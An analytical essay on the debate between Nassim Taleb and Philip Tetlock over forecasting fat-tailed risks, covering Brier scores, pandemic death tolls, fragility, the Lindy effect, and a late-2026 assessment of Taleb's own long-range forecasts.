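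A forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 0.63% is wrong by about half a percentage point. This raises the expected Brier score by only the square of that gap, or 0.00003. A rival who gave the correct figure would need about 3,600 independent questions to build a lead of twice its standard error. But someone who set aside money using the distribution behind the 0.1% forecast would have less than a twentieth of what they needed. Taleb gives a more extreme case, in which changing the exponent from about 1.23 to 1.01 doubles the chance of passing a threshold, from 2% to 4%, and multiplies the expected loss by 37.

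With a bell curve, the problem nearly disappears. Taleb calculates that events beyond a threshold with a 1-in-100 chance are, on average, only about 15% larger than the threshold, and that at 1 in 10,000 they are about 6% larger. A person who knows the chance of passing the threshold then knows almost everything about the expected loss. With a Pareto distribution, the average size of events beyond a threshold stays the same multiple of that threshold, however high it is. At an exponent of 1.1, that multiple is 11.

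Greater uncertainty can lower the probability of success while raising the payoff. Taleb also calculates what happens when an investment's average value stays the same but its possible outcomes spread out. If the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) rises from 0.5 to 2, the chance that the investment ends above its starting value falls from 40% to 16%, but the share of its average value that comes from those successes rises from 60% to 84%. Venture capitalists are in roughly this position, since they can be wrong about most start-ups and still get rich from one.

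### Pandemics and single numbers

In June 2020 Taleb (2020) attacked the people who had published single-number forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, writing that they "would have been wrong even if they got the prediction right". *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives the full argument. It responds to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his colleagues, who had declared that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. The *International Journal of Forecasting* later published both papers in the same issue.

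Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 historical pandemics that each killed more than 1,000 people and estimated a tail exponent below 1. Random samples of 30 of the 72 gave similar results. With such an exponent, the average death toll never stabilizes, because a new pandemic eventually kills more people than all the earlier ones combined. Exponents a little above 1 are hardly better in practice. Taleb and colleagues write that at about 1.13, a researcher would need 100 trillion observations to estimate the average as reliably as with 30 observations from a bell curve. They suggest treating any quantity with an exponent of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast.

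Suppose the exponent for pandemics is 0.5 and the smallest one kills 1,000 people. Half of all pandemics then kill fewer than 4,000, a quarter kill more than 16,000, and one in a hundred kills more than 10 million. The average is infinite unless the forecaster adds a ceiling, and the obvious one is the world's population of 8 billion. The average is then about 2.8 million deaths, 700 times the median of 4,000. Nearly all of that average comes from pandemics worse than most on record.

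Taleb and colleagues go too far in treating every single-number forecast of such a quantity as meaningless. In this example, 4,000 is a correct forecast of the median, and anyone can check it by seeing whether about half of pandemics fall below it. But it would be a terrible basis for deciding how many hospital beds to build, which is the use they have in mind.

In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) analyzed a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes. The errors in single-number forecasts themselves appeared to have very fat tails, so the average of many experts' answers may never settle on a stable value. Averaging worked well in Tetlock's studies because his forecasters gave probabilities, which can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points. When experts estimate the number of deaths, one wild guess can affect the average more than a hundred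 sensible ones.

Taleb and colleagues think this is also why tournaments use yes-or-no questions, and they call the results the "superforecasting" masquerade. Even when a quantity varies wildly, the share of cases above a given threshold stabilizes quickly as cases accumulate, because each case counts as 0 or 1. *Predictability of Extreme Events in Social Media* deliberately uses this property to study which online items will attract enormous attention. It predicts whether an item will pass a threshold, so that the most popular items cannot distort the results. Taleb's group and the paper's researchers agree that yes-or-no questions are easier, and the easier question is good enough for a website that only wants to know which items will be popular.

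### Tetlock's reply

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournament was never meant to measure tails. The American intelligence agency that ran it wanted analysts to give better answers to questions that would resolve soon. It chose events that its question writers considered between 10% and 90% likely, such as whether the Assad government in Syria would collapse in 2013. Nobody had tested whether superforecasters could handle much rarer events, and Tetlock and his colleagues say there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer.

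They also argue that the two research programmes complement each other. Better forecasters tell real threats from false ones more often, and Taleb's work bears on the separate question of how many false alarms a society should accept. They illustrate this with ROC curves for hypothetical forecasters, modelled roughly on the tournament results.

| Share of real events caught | False alarms with superforecasters | False alarms with ordinary forecasters |
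|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The last row counts against their case. A government that must not miss a catastrophe has to set its threshold so low that it will get false alarms 90% of the time with the best forecasters and 96% of the time with ordinary ones. The skill is most valuable when a missed event and a false alarm would do about equal harm, and those are not the events Taleb worries about.

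The best argument from Tetlock and colleagues is that extreme caution depends on probabilities that nobody states. Taleb and colleagues admit that "there are frivolous risk claims" and limit their demand for precaution to dangers that spread and multiply, as epidemics do. Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone can separate frivolous claims from serious ones without judging how likely they are. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening story could stop genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Taleb's test does some of this sorting, because viruses are contagious and car crashes are not. But a government with a limited budget cannot use it to decide whether to spend more on natural viruses or engineered ones, as both can spread.

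Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. The expected loss from a pandemic is its chance multiplied by its average size, so a tenfold rise in the chance makes the expected loss ten times larger, even if nobody knows the size. A better probability estimate is therefore still useful when sizes have fat tails, though it isn't enough on its own.

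They also point out that Taleb praised Tetlock's earlier research in *The Black Swan* because it exposed experts as poor forecasters. That research relied on the same kind of score, so they ask why he rejects the later tournaments, in which some forecasters did well. A reasonable answer, though Taleb has not given it in this exchange, is that estimating a probability is easier than estimating both a probability and a size. Experts who fail at the easier task will almost certainly fail at the harder one, but those who pass may still fail at it.

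### The 2023 answer

*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) rejects the idea that the programmes are complementary. Tetlock had cited the 2013 paper in support of that idea. Taleb replied that the paper says the opposite where fat tails are concerned, and that this was why he had refused to take part in the intelligence agency's tournament. Tetlock recalls inviting him to help design questions sensitive to tail risks. The abstract of the 2013 paper supports Taleb on the narrower point that yes-or-no bets are a poor substitute for protection against real losses, but it does not call such forecasts worthless.

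Their main argument concerns the difference between tail probability, the chance P(K) of passing a threshold K, and tail expectation, the expected loss from everything beyond it. For a quantity that cannot be negative, the tail expectation is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with x running from K upward

A yes-or-no question can provide the first term, which is the chance of passing the threshold multiplied by the size at the threshold. The second term adds up the chances of passing every higher threshold. In the example with an exponent of 1.1 and a threshold of 100, the first term is 0.63 and the second is 6.3, so the yes-or-no question accounts for only about a tenth of the expected loss. With an exponent of 1.5, it accounts for a third.

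The formula also allows a compromise because its second term contains only yes-or-no probabilities. Forecasters could estimate the chance of more than 100 deaths, more than 1,000, more than 10,000 and so on. For an exponent of 1.5 this would work fairly well, because events with more than 10,000 deaths contribute only 10% of the expected loss beyond 100. For an exponent of 1.1, events with more than a million deaths still contribute 40%, and each event has only about a 1-in-4-million chance of being that large. No tournament could score forecasts of such events. Tetlock and colleagues accept that assessing tails would require forecasts of the whole range of outcomes and a scoring rule that penalizes mistakes about tiny probabilities more heavily.

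The new result in the 2023 paper concerns the reverse problem of finding the size that matches a chosen probability. Dutch engineers face this problem when they build a dyke that the sea should overtop only very rarely. The table gives the size that an event has a given chance of exceeding.

| Chance | Bell curve (standard deviations above average) | Pareto, exponent 1.1 | Pareto, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
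| 1% | 2.3 | 66 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 124 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 534 | 1,000,000 |

An engineer who mistakes a 0.5% chance for a 1% chance makes a trivial error under a bell curve, but builds to a quarter of the right size under the last distribution. Taleb and colleagues prove that a small error in the probability can correspond to an unlimited error in the size. They model the forecaster's uncertainty about the probability with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 shaped by two parameters, a and b. The expected size is infinite if the tail exponent is 1/a or less.

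The proof is correct, but it matters less the more the forecaster knows. Someone who considers every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely has an a of 1, so the expected size is infinite for pandemics. Someone who believes the chance is 1%, give or take half a point, has an a of about 4. The expected size is then infinite only for exponents of 0.25 or less, although the variance of the size is infinite for exponents up to 0.5. More precise probabilities therefore make the matching size easier to estimate, which supports Tetlock's case more than Taleb's.

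Taleb and colleagues also doubt that the tournaments have any practical value. They ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any military decision. It probably would not, but Tetlock's example of a rise from 1% to 10% is much harder to dismiss. They ask, too, why people who forecast so well have not made a fortune betting on sport and elections, where yes-or-no forecasts are what a gambler needs. This is a fair question about the skill of superforecasters, but it has no bearing on tails.

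### One event in twenty-five years

With fat tails, the worst event to expect also grows with the horizon. If one event a year is drawn from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1 and a minimum size of 1, the median size of the worst event is about 1.9 over one year, 26 over 25 years and 92 over a century.

Anything that grows by compounding has a further problem. Taleb and colleagues note that modest errors in a growth rate can produce a fat tail in the quantity itself. Suppose that a forecaster underestimates the yearly growth rate by an uncertain amount that averages m, follows an exponential distribution and lasts for the whole period. For the outcome to exceed the forecast by a factor of x after h years, the error must be at least ln(x)/h a year. The chance of that is

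x^(−1/(m × h))

which is a Pareto distribution whose exponent shrinks as the horizon grows. The next table uses an average error of two percentage points a year.

| Years ahead | Tail exponent | Average size of outcomes beyond a threshold, as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 1 | Infinite |

A mistake that is harmless next year becomes unmanageable over fifty years if it persists. If errors were independent from year to year, the tail of the distribution would stay much thinner. Real quantities also run into limits, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect.

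A forecaster can therefore have an excellent score over 25 years and still miss the event that mattered most. Imagine someone who gives each of 40 events a 2% chance of happening in the next 25 years. Only one happens, a war that kills millions. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.024, about half that of Tetlock's nuclear experts on 25-year forecasts. A second forecaster, who gave the war a 50% chance and each of the other events 20%, scores 0.045. That score is almost twice as bad, but a government deciding whether to build shelters would have done better to listen to the second forecaster.

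The nuclear experts' record is still good, because they were asked which countries would declare a bomb and mostly knew. But their scores don't indicate how much damage a bomb would do if one of those countries used it. For losses from war, disease and financial collapse, Taleb's argument is therefore stronger than the sentence about next summer, because it would hold even if forecasters answered every yes-or-no question correctly at every horizon.

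### Questions where size adds nothing

Some outcomes have only two values. Taleb lists elections, whether a particular patient will survive for a given time, and whether a particular customer will buy a product. Tetlock's border questions are also of this kind, because a region either became independent or did not, so fat tails do not explain the forecasters' weak results on borders at 25 years. The argument about fat tails applies only to the consequences of a border change. Czechoslovakia split peacefully in 1993, while the break-up of Yugoslavia caused years of war, so a neighbouring country preparing for refugees would have needed to know more than whether the borders would move.

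The argument is also weak for quantities with thin tails, such as the number of pensioners in 25 years. A forecast with a realistic error range covers nearly everything that could happen, and the few outcomes outside the range are not much worse than those at its edge. The exception is an event that kills many people at once, such as a severe pandemic, because lifespans are then no longer independent.

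Taleb's two examples also differ in how large a forecast error can be. The American pension deficit cannot exceed the system's total spending, which limits the error of even a very poor forecast. The price of oil has no such ceiling. A forecaster who correctly predicts that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel has not told an airline whether to prepare for $110 or $300.

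## Taleb's own long-range forecasts

Taleb has made forecasts decades ahead himself. In November 2010 *The Economist* asked several people to look 25 years ahead for the 25th edition of its yearly collection of predictions (Experientia, *The world in 2036*). In *The World in 2036*, Taleb (2010) argued that long-term predictions are possible "on the basis of the prevalence of forecasting errors". Organisations that depend on predictions coming true, such as banks that borrow heavily because they expect calm markets, will eventually break because predictions often fail. Taleb expected this to happen by 2036, writing that "Anything fragile today will be broken by then."

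### Fragility

Taleb calls something fragile if harm to it grows faster than the size of the shock. Taleb (2012), in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, retells a story about a king who swore to crush his son with a large stone. An adviser told him to cut the stone into pebbles and throw those, which did far less harm although the total weight was the same. Likewise, hitting a wall once at 50 miles an hour damages a car more than hitting it ten times at 5. Taleb's test is to double the shock and see whether the harm more than doubles.

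Taleb argues that large shocks must harm fragile things disproportionately more than small ones do. If small knocks did damage in proportion to their size, a coffee cup would not survive a week of ordinary use. A fragile thing can therefore show little damage for years until a large shock destroys it.

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Taleb said he could call a bridge fragile without knowing which truck would break it. Tetlock's team made the same point about a house on a steep slope. If the chance of a truck heavy enough to break the bridge crossing it is 5% in any year, the bridge will probably survive next year, but the chance that it breaks within 25 years is 72%.

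Taleb is using his critics' arithmetic here, and like them he needs a yearly rate. His test for fragility does not provide one.

| Yearly chance of a fatal shock | Chance of breaking within 25 years |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 9% | 91% |

Taleb's claim that anything fragile will be broken by 2036 implies that fragile things have a yearly risk of breaking of about 9% or more. At that rate, half of them would break within about seven years, so hardly anything that has stood for a century can have faced that risk all along. Taleb answers that the risk has risen, because debt and closer connections make shocks spread faster and further. He may be right, but he gave no estimate of the new rate. If an institution he called fragile is still standing in 2036, he could also say that it was not fragile.

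He applied the same arithmetic to bitcoin in *Bitcoin, Currencies, and Fragility* (Taleb, 2021). Bitcoin pays no income and needs people to keep maintaining its ledger. He argues that if such an asset has any chance of becoming worthless, it is worth nothing today. With a 1% chance of collapse each year, it has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. Taleb makes an exception for an asset whose price is certain to grow fast enough forever to offset the risk, but he does not think this is realistic.

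Taleb uses the law of iterated expectations to argue that if bitcoin will be worth zero in the future, it is worth zero now. He used the same law in *The Black Swan* to argue that nobody can predict inventions. His bitcoin forecast gives no date for the collapse. Even if his reasoning is right, someone who plans to hold bitcoin for thirty years would still have a 74% chance of selling before the collapse.

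### The Lindy effect

In *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb advises people to forecast by subtraction. In *The future will not be cool* (Taleb, 2012), an excerpt from the book, he says that people imagine the future by adding inventions to the present, when they should remove from it what is fragile. He accepts that something new will replace what is removed but says nobody can predict what.

To decide what to remove, he uses the Lindy effect, named after a New York delicatessen popular with comedians. For things that do not age as people do, such as books and technologies, the expected remaining life grows with the age already reached. Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, derives a formula for lifetimes that follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α:

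expected remaining life = age / (α − 1)

If α is 2, the expected remaining life equals the age. Taleb expects a book that has been in print for forty years to stay in print for another forty. If it lasts ten more years, he expects another fifty. He also says that every year of survival "doubles the additional life expectancy", but in his example each extra year adds only one year to it.

The expected life is an average, and a few very old books raise it. With an exponent of 2, half of all forty-year-old books will go out of print within 17 years. The formula works only for exponents above 1.

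Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the expected remaining life of things can grow with age even if they don't become any stronger. Suppose that each book has its own constant but unknown yearly chance of going out of print. Books with a high chance disappear early, so a book that has lasted 300 years probably has a low one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a similar case two centuries ago. If every possible failure rate is equally likely at the start, and something has survived n trials, the chance that it fails on the next is 1/(n + 2), or about 2% after fifty yearly trials. The Lindy effect is therefore one way to estimate, from a past record alone, the yearly failure rate that Taleb's fragility argument lacks.

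*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) provides some direct evidence for the effect. It measured how long about 9,700 items of Wikipedia content lasted, divided into six groups by type. In every group, older content was less likely to change. It estimates that the rate of change fell by roughly 36% to 44% each time the content's age doubled. The effect was strongest in the most volatile group, perhaps because editors had repeatedly checked the facts that survived there.

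The weak point is the choice of reference class. Taleb claims that the Lindy effect holds at every level of grouping, for each type of car as well as for cars in general. Ord gives radioactive atoms as a counterexample. In a mixture of unknown isotopes, an atom that has lasted a long time is probably of a stable kind, so its expected life is longer, but age makes no difference among atoms of one known isotope. The choice of class also matters for technology. A forecaster can count the telephone as 150 years old or the smartphone as about thirty, and get very different forecasts for the device in someone's pocket. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a forum post about the carts that once took swimmers into the sea, also discusses how to define the thing whose age counts.

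Age can be a poor guide to how long a technology will last, even when its class is clear. Horses had pulled vehicles for thousands of years when the first cars appeared in the 1880s, but within about fifty years horses had nearly vanished from city streets in rich countries. Cook warns that forecasters must also use any other information they have, such as signs that a technology is in decline. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, goes further and accepts forecasts from age alone only where nothing suggests a natural time scale.

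The best-known test was by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who predicted in 1993 how much longer 44 Broadway plays would run, using only their ages. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% ranges. But those ranges were wide, running from 1/39 of a play's age to 39 times its age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* notes that his range for the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, was about 3 to 4,800 years, which anyone could have written down without analysis. Ord adds that if someone guessed in every year of every person's life that the person's remaining years would equal their age, half the guesses would be too high and half too low, though this is still a terrible way to estimate how long an 80-year-old will live.

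### The 2036 forecasts in late 2026

Nobody can give Taleb's 2036 forecasts a final score for another ten years. He also gave no probabilities, which rules out a Brier score unless he meant each forecast as 100% certain.

| Forecast for 2036 | Position in late 2026 | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nation-states only "cosmetically alive", replaced in practice by city-states and small states | No sign of it | Too vague |
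| Currencies pegged to something without a government, such as gold | No major currency | Yes |
| Large, indebted, listed companies that pay bonuses gone | Many still exist | Only after defining "gone" |
| Most technologies over 25 years old still around | True so far | Yes |
| Severe biological and electronic pandemics | COVID-19 in 2020, and the WannaCry computer worm in 2017 | The biological half |
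| A religious revival, smaller gains from science, contempt for academic economics | Open to argument | Too vague |

The nation-state forecast looks wrong so far. During the pandemic, governments closed their borders and paid the wages of millions of people. In 2021 Taleb put government's share of Western economies at 30% to 60%. He expected small states to take over and be obsessively careful with money, but most large rich countries have more public debt relative to their economies than in 2010. His two methods also conflict here. The Lindy effect with an exponent of 2 gives a country that has existed for 200 years a 79% chance of lasting another 25.

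The currency forecast has more support from the Lindy effect than from events. The United States ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, so the system of unpegged money was 39 years old in 2010. Under the Lindy effect with an exponent of 2, that system had a 50% chance of lasting until 2026 and a 36% chance of lasting until 2036, so its survival is weak evidence against the forecast. But currencies such as Hong Kong's and Saudi Arabia's are still pegged to the dollar. Zimbabwe launched a currency partly backed by gold in 2024 and devalued it by over 40% within six months.

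Taleb's later work weakens this forecast. He wrote in 2021 that developed economies have trouble tying their money to a commodity, and that bitcoin, which he had praised in 2018, had failed as a "currency without government". *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) adds that regulation is also an obstacle, because international rules require a bank to hold capital equal to the full value of its bitcoin.

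Some of the companies Taleb had in mind have gone, such as Credit Suisse, which UBS took over in 2023, but Goldman Sachs is still large and listed. Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet, among the world's most valuable companies, were all listed well before 2010, whereas Taleb expected the large companies of 2036 to be new. Even a long list of vanished companies would not prove him right, because many companies disappear anyway. If mergers and failures remove 3% of all listed companies a year, 53% will be gone after 25 years, whether or not debt makes companies fragile. A fair test would compare indebted companies with debt-free ones of the same size and age.

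His examples of lasting technologies were cars, planes, bicycles, voice-only telephones, espresso machines and bookshelves. In *5 Predictions From Nassim Taleb for 2036* (2010), the blog Technoccult called all of them safe bets except the telephone. The criticism was reasonable, since anyone predicting "no change" would have given the same list, and in 2021 Taleb himself called the telephone call "obsolete". His general claim is bolder than these examples, because with an exponent of 2 it implies that only technologies older than about 60 years have a better than even chance of lasting another 25.

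Taleb's forecast of a severe biological pandemic was correct and useful, but such a pandemic was also likely. Influenza caused four pandemics between 1918 and 2010, which suggests a chance of about two in three over 25 years, though not all four were severe. Technoccult objected that Taleb could not have derived this forecast from other people's forecasting errors; a simple base rate would have been enough to make it.

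### Later lists and judgements about countries

Taleb came closer to a testable forecast in 2019, when he listed things likely to break within about ten years and expected that "3-7 out of 10 items will be gone". According to Fadilpašić's *Fiat Money May Break in a Decade, Says Author of 'Black Swan'*, the list included seed oils; statins and most psychiatric drugs; government-issued money; the Saudi regime; desktop computers; national airlines; the new atheist movement; behavioural economics; and CNN. If the yearly risk is steady, two to five of these nine entries should have gone by now. Seven clearly have not, and it is a matter of opinion whether the new atheist movement and behavioural economics have declined enough to count. At most two are therefore gone, which is at or below the bottom of the expected range, with three years left.

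Taleb's judgements about whole countries have been no better. The Moscow Times' *Author* (2011) reports him saying in 2011 that Russia had "resilience" and that the United States "can't sustain shocks". Russia has withstood severe sanctions since then, but the rouble has lost more than half its value against the dollar. The American economy passed its pre-pandemic size within about a year of the pandemic's start.

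In *Antifragile*, Taleb also contrasted Syria, which had centralized its economy, with Lebanon, which was richer and less centralized. Syria did collapse into civil war, a success for his method. But Lebanon defaulted on its debts in 2020 and went through one of the worst economic crises in modern times. Scott Alexander noted the contrast with the book's praise of Lebanon in his review on Astral Codex Ten.

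### Treasury bonds and hyperinflation

Two of Taleb's best-known forecasts failed much sooner. In *Time to tackle the real evil*, Taleb and Spitznagel (2009) wrote that errors in economic projections would get larger, so that central banks' money creation would lead "not to inflation but to hyper-inflation". They gave no probability or date. US consumer prices rose by less than 2% a year on average in the 2010s. Annual inflation reached 9% in 2022, but economists usually define hyperinflation as price rises of at least 50% a month.

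In February 2010, at a conference in Moscow, Taleb called betting against US Treasury bonds "a no brainer" and said every human being should do it. He recommended keeping the bet while Ben Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve and Lawrence Summers advised the White House, according to Artful Articulations' *Taleb says 'every human' should short U.S. Treasuries* (2010), which reproduces Bloomberg's report. The bet pays if yields rise, because bond prices then fall. The ten-year yield was about 3.6% when he spoke, about 3.3% when Summers left at the end of 2010, and about 2.7% when Bernanke left in early 2014, so the bet lost money whether it ended with Summers's departure or Bernanke's.

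Taleb repeated his warning at the same conference a year later, although the yield had fallen by 0.21 points by then, according to InvestmentNews' *Nassim Taleb* (2011). The trade would not have worked over a longer horizon either, since the yield was about 1.6% in February 2020 and did not rise well above its 2010 level until late 2022.

When critics raised these forecasts, Taleb denied that he had been wrong and said he had done "OK" on the trades. The economist Noah Smith, in *Of brains and balls* (Noahpinion, 2014), calculated that this was possible if Taleb had sold within about three months, but then he would not have followed his own public advice. Taleb also accused the journalist John Aziz of picking out one statement. According to Aziz's article in The Week, *Nassim Taleb used to be my hero*, Taleb said he had made 700,000 trades in his career and been "wrong" on 650,000 to 695,000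 of them.

His defence makes sense for the kind of trading he describes. Someone who is right on 50,000 of 700,000 trades breaks even if the average gain is 13 times the average loss. If only 5,000 are right, the average gain must be 139 times the average loss. In 2010 Taleb also recommended options that would pay off hugely in a hyperinflation, while warning that they had only "a very small probability of making money". This was consistent with his views on fat tails. But Alexander asks in the same review why markets would not already charge the full price for such protection, and a string of losing bets does not show that markets undercharge.

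The defence does not cover the rest of what he said. A forecaster who gives hyperinflation a 3% chance should not write that money creation "will" lead to it, and telling every human being to bet against a bond is different from advising them to buy a cheap option. Both forecasts were confident claims with no error range, which is the fault he finds in others. His "3-7 out of 10" in 2019 was a clear improvement.

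### What Taleb's method leaves open

Taleb's forecasts fit his argument best when they concern whether something will happen at some point in a long period, because he does not need to know the year, the trigger or what comes next. His argument casts doubt on forecasts of the oil price in 2036 or the invention that will replace the smartphone, and he has attempted neither.

A 25-year probability that North Korea will test a nuclear weapon is the same kind of forecast that Taleb makes himself. The nuclear experts looked at a country's weapons programme and its enemies as an engineer looks at a bridge and its traffic, and they went further than Taleb did in 2010 by stating a number. He cannot consistently reject their method. If people can estimate yearly risks at least roughly, long-range probabilities are legitimate, and anyone can score them. Otherwise, Taleb had no basis for saying that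 25 years would be long enough for fragile things to break. He could still advise people to strengthen a weak bridge, because that advice does not depend on a deadline.
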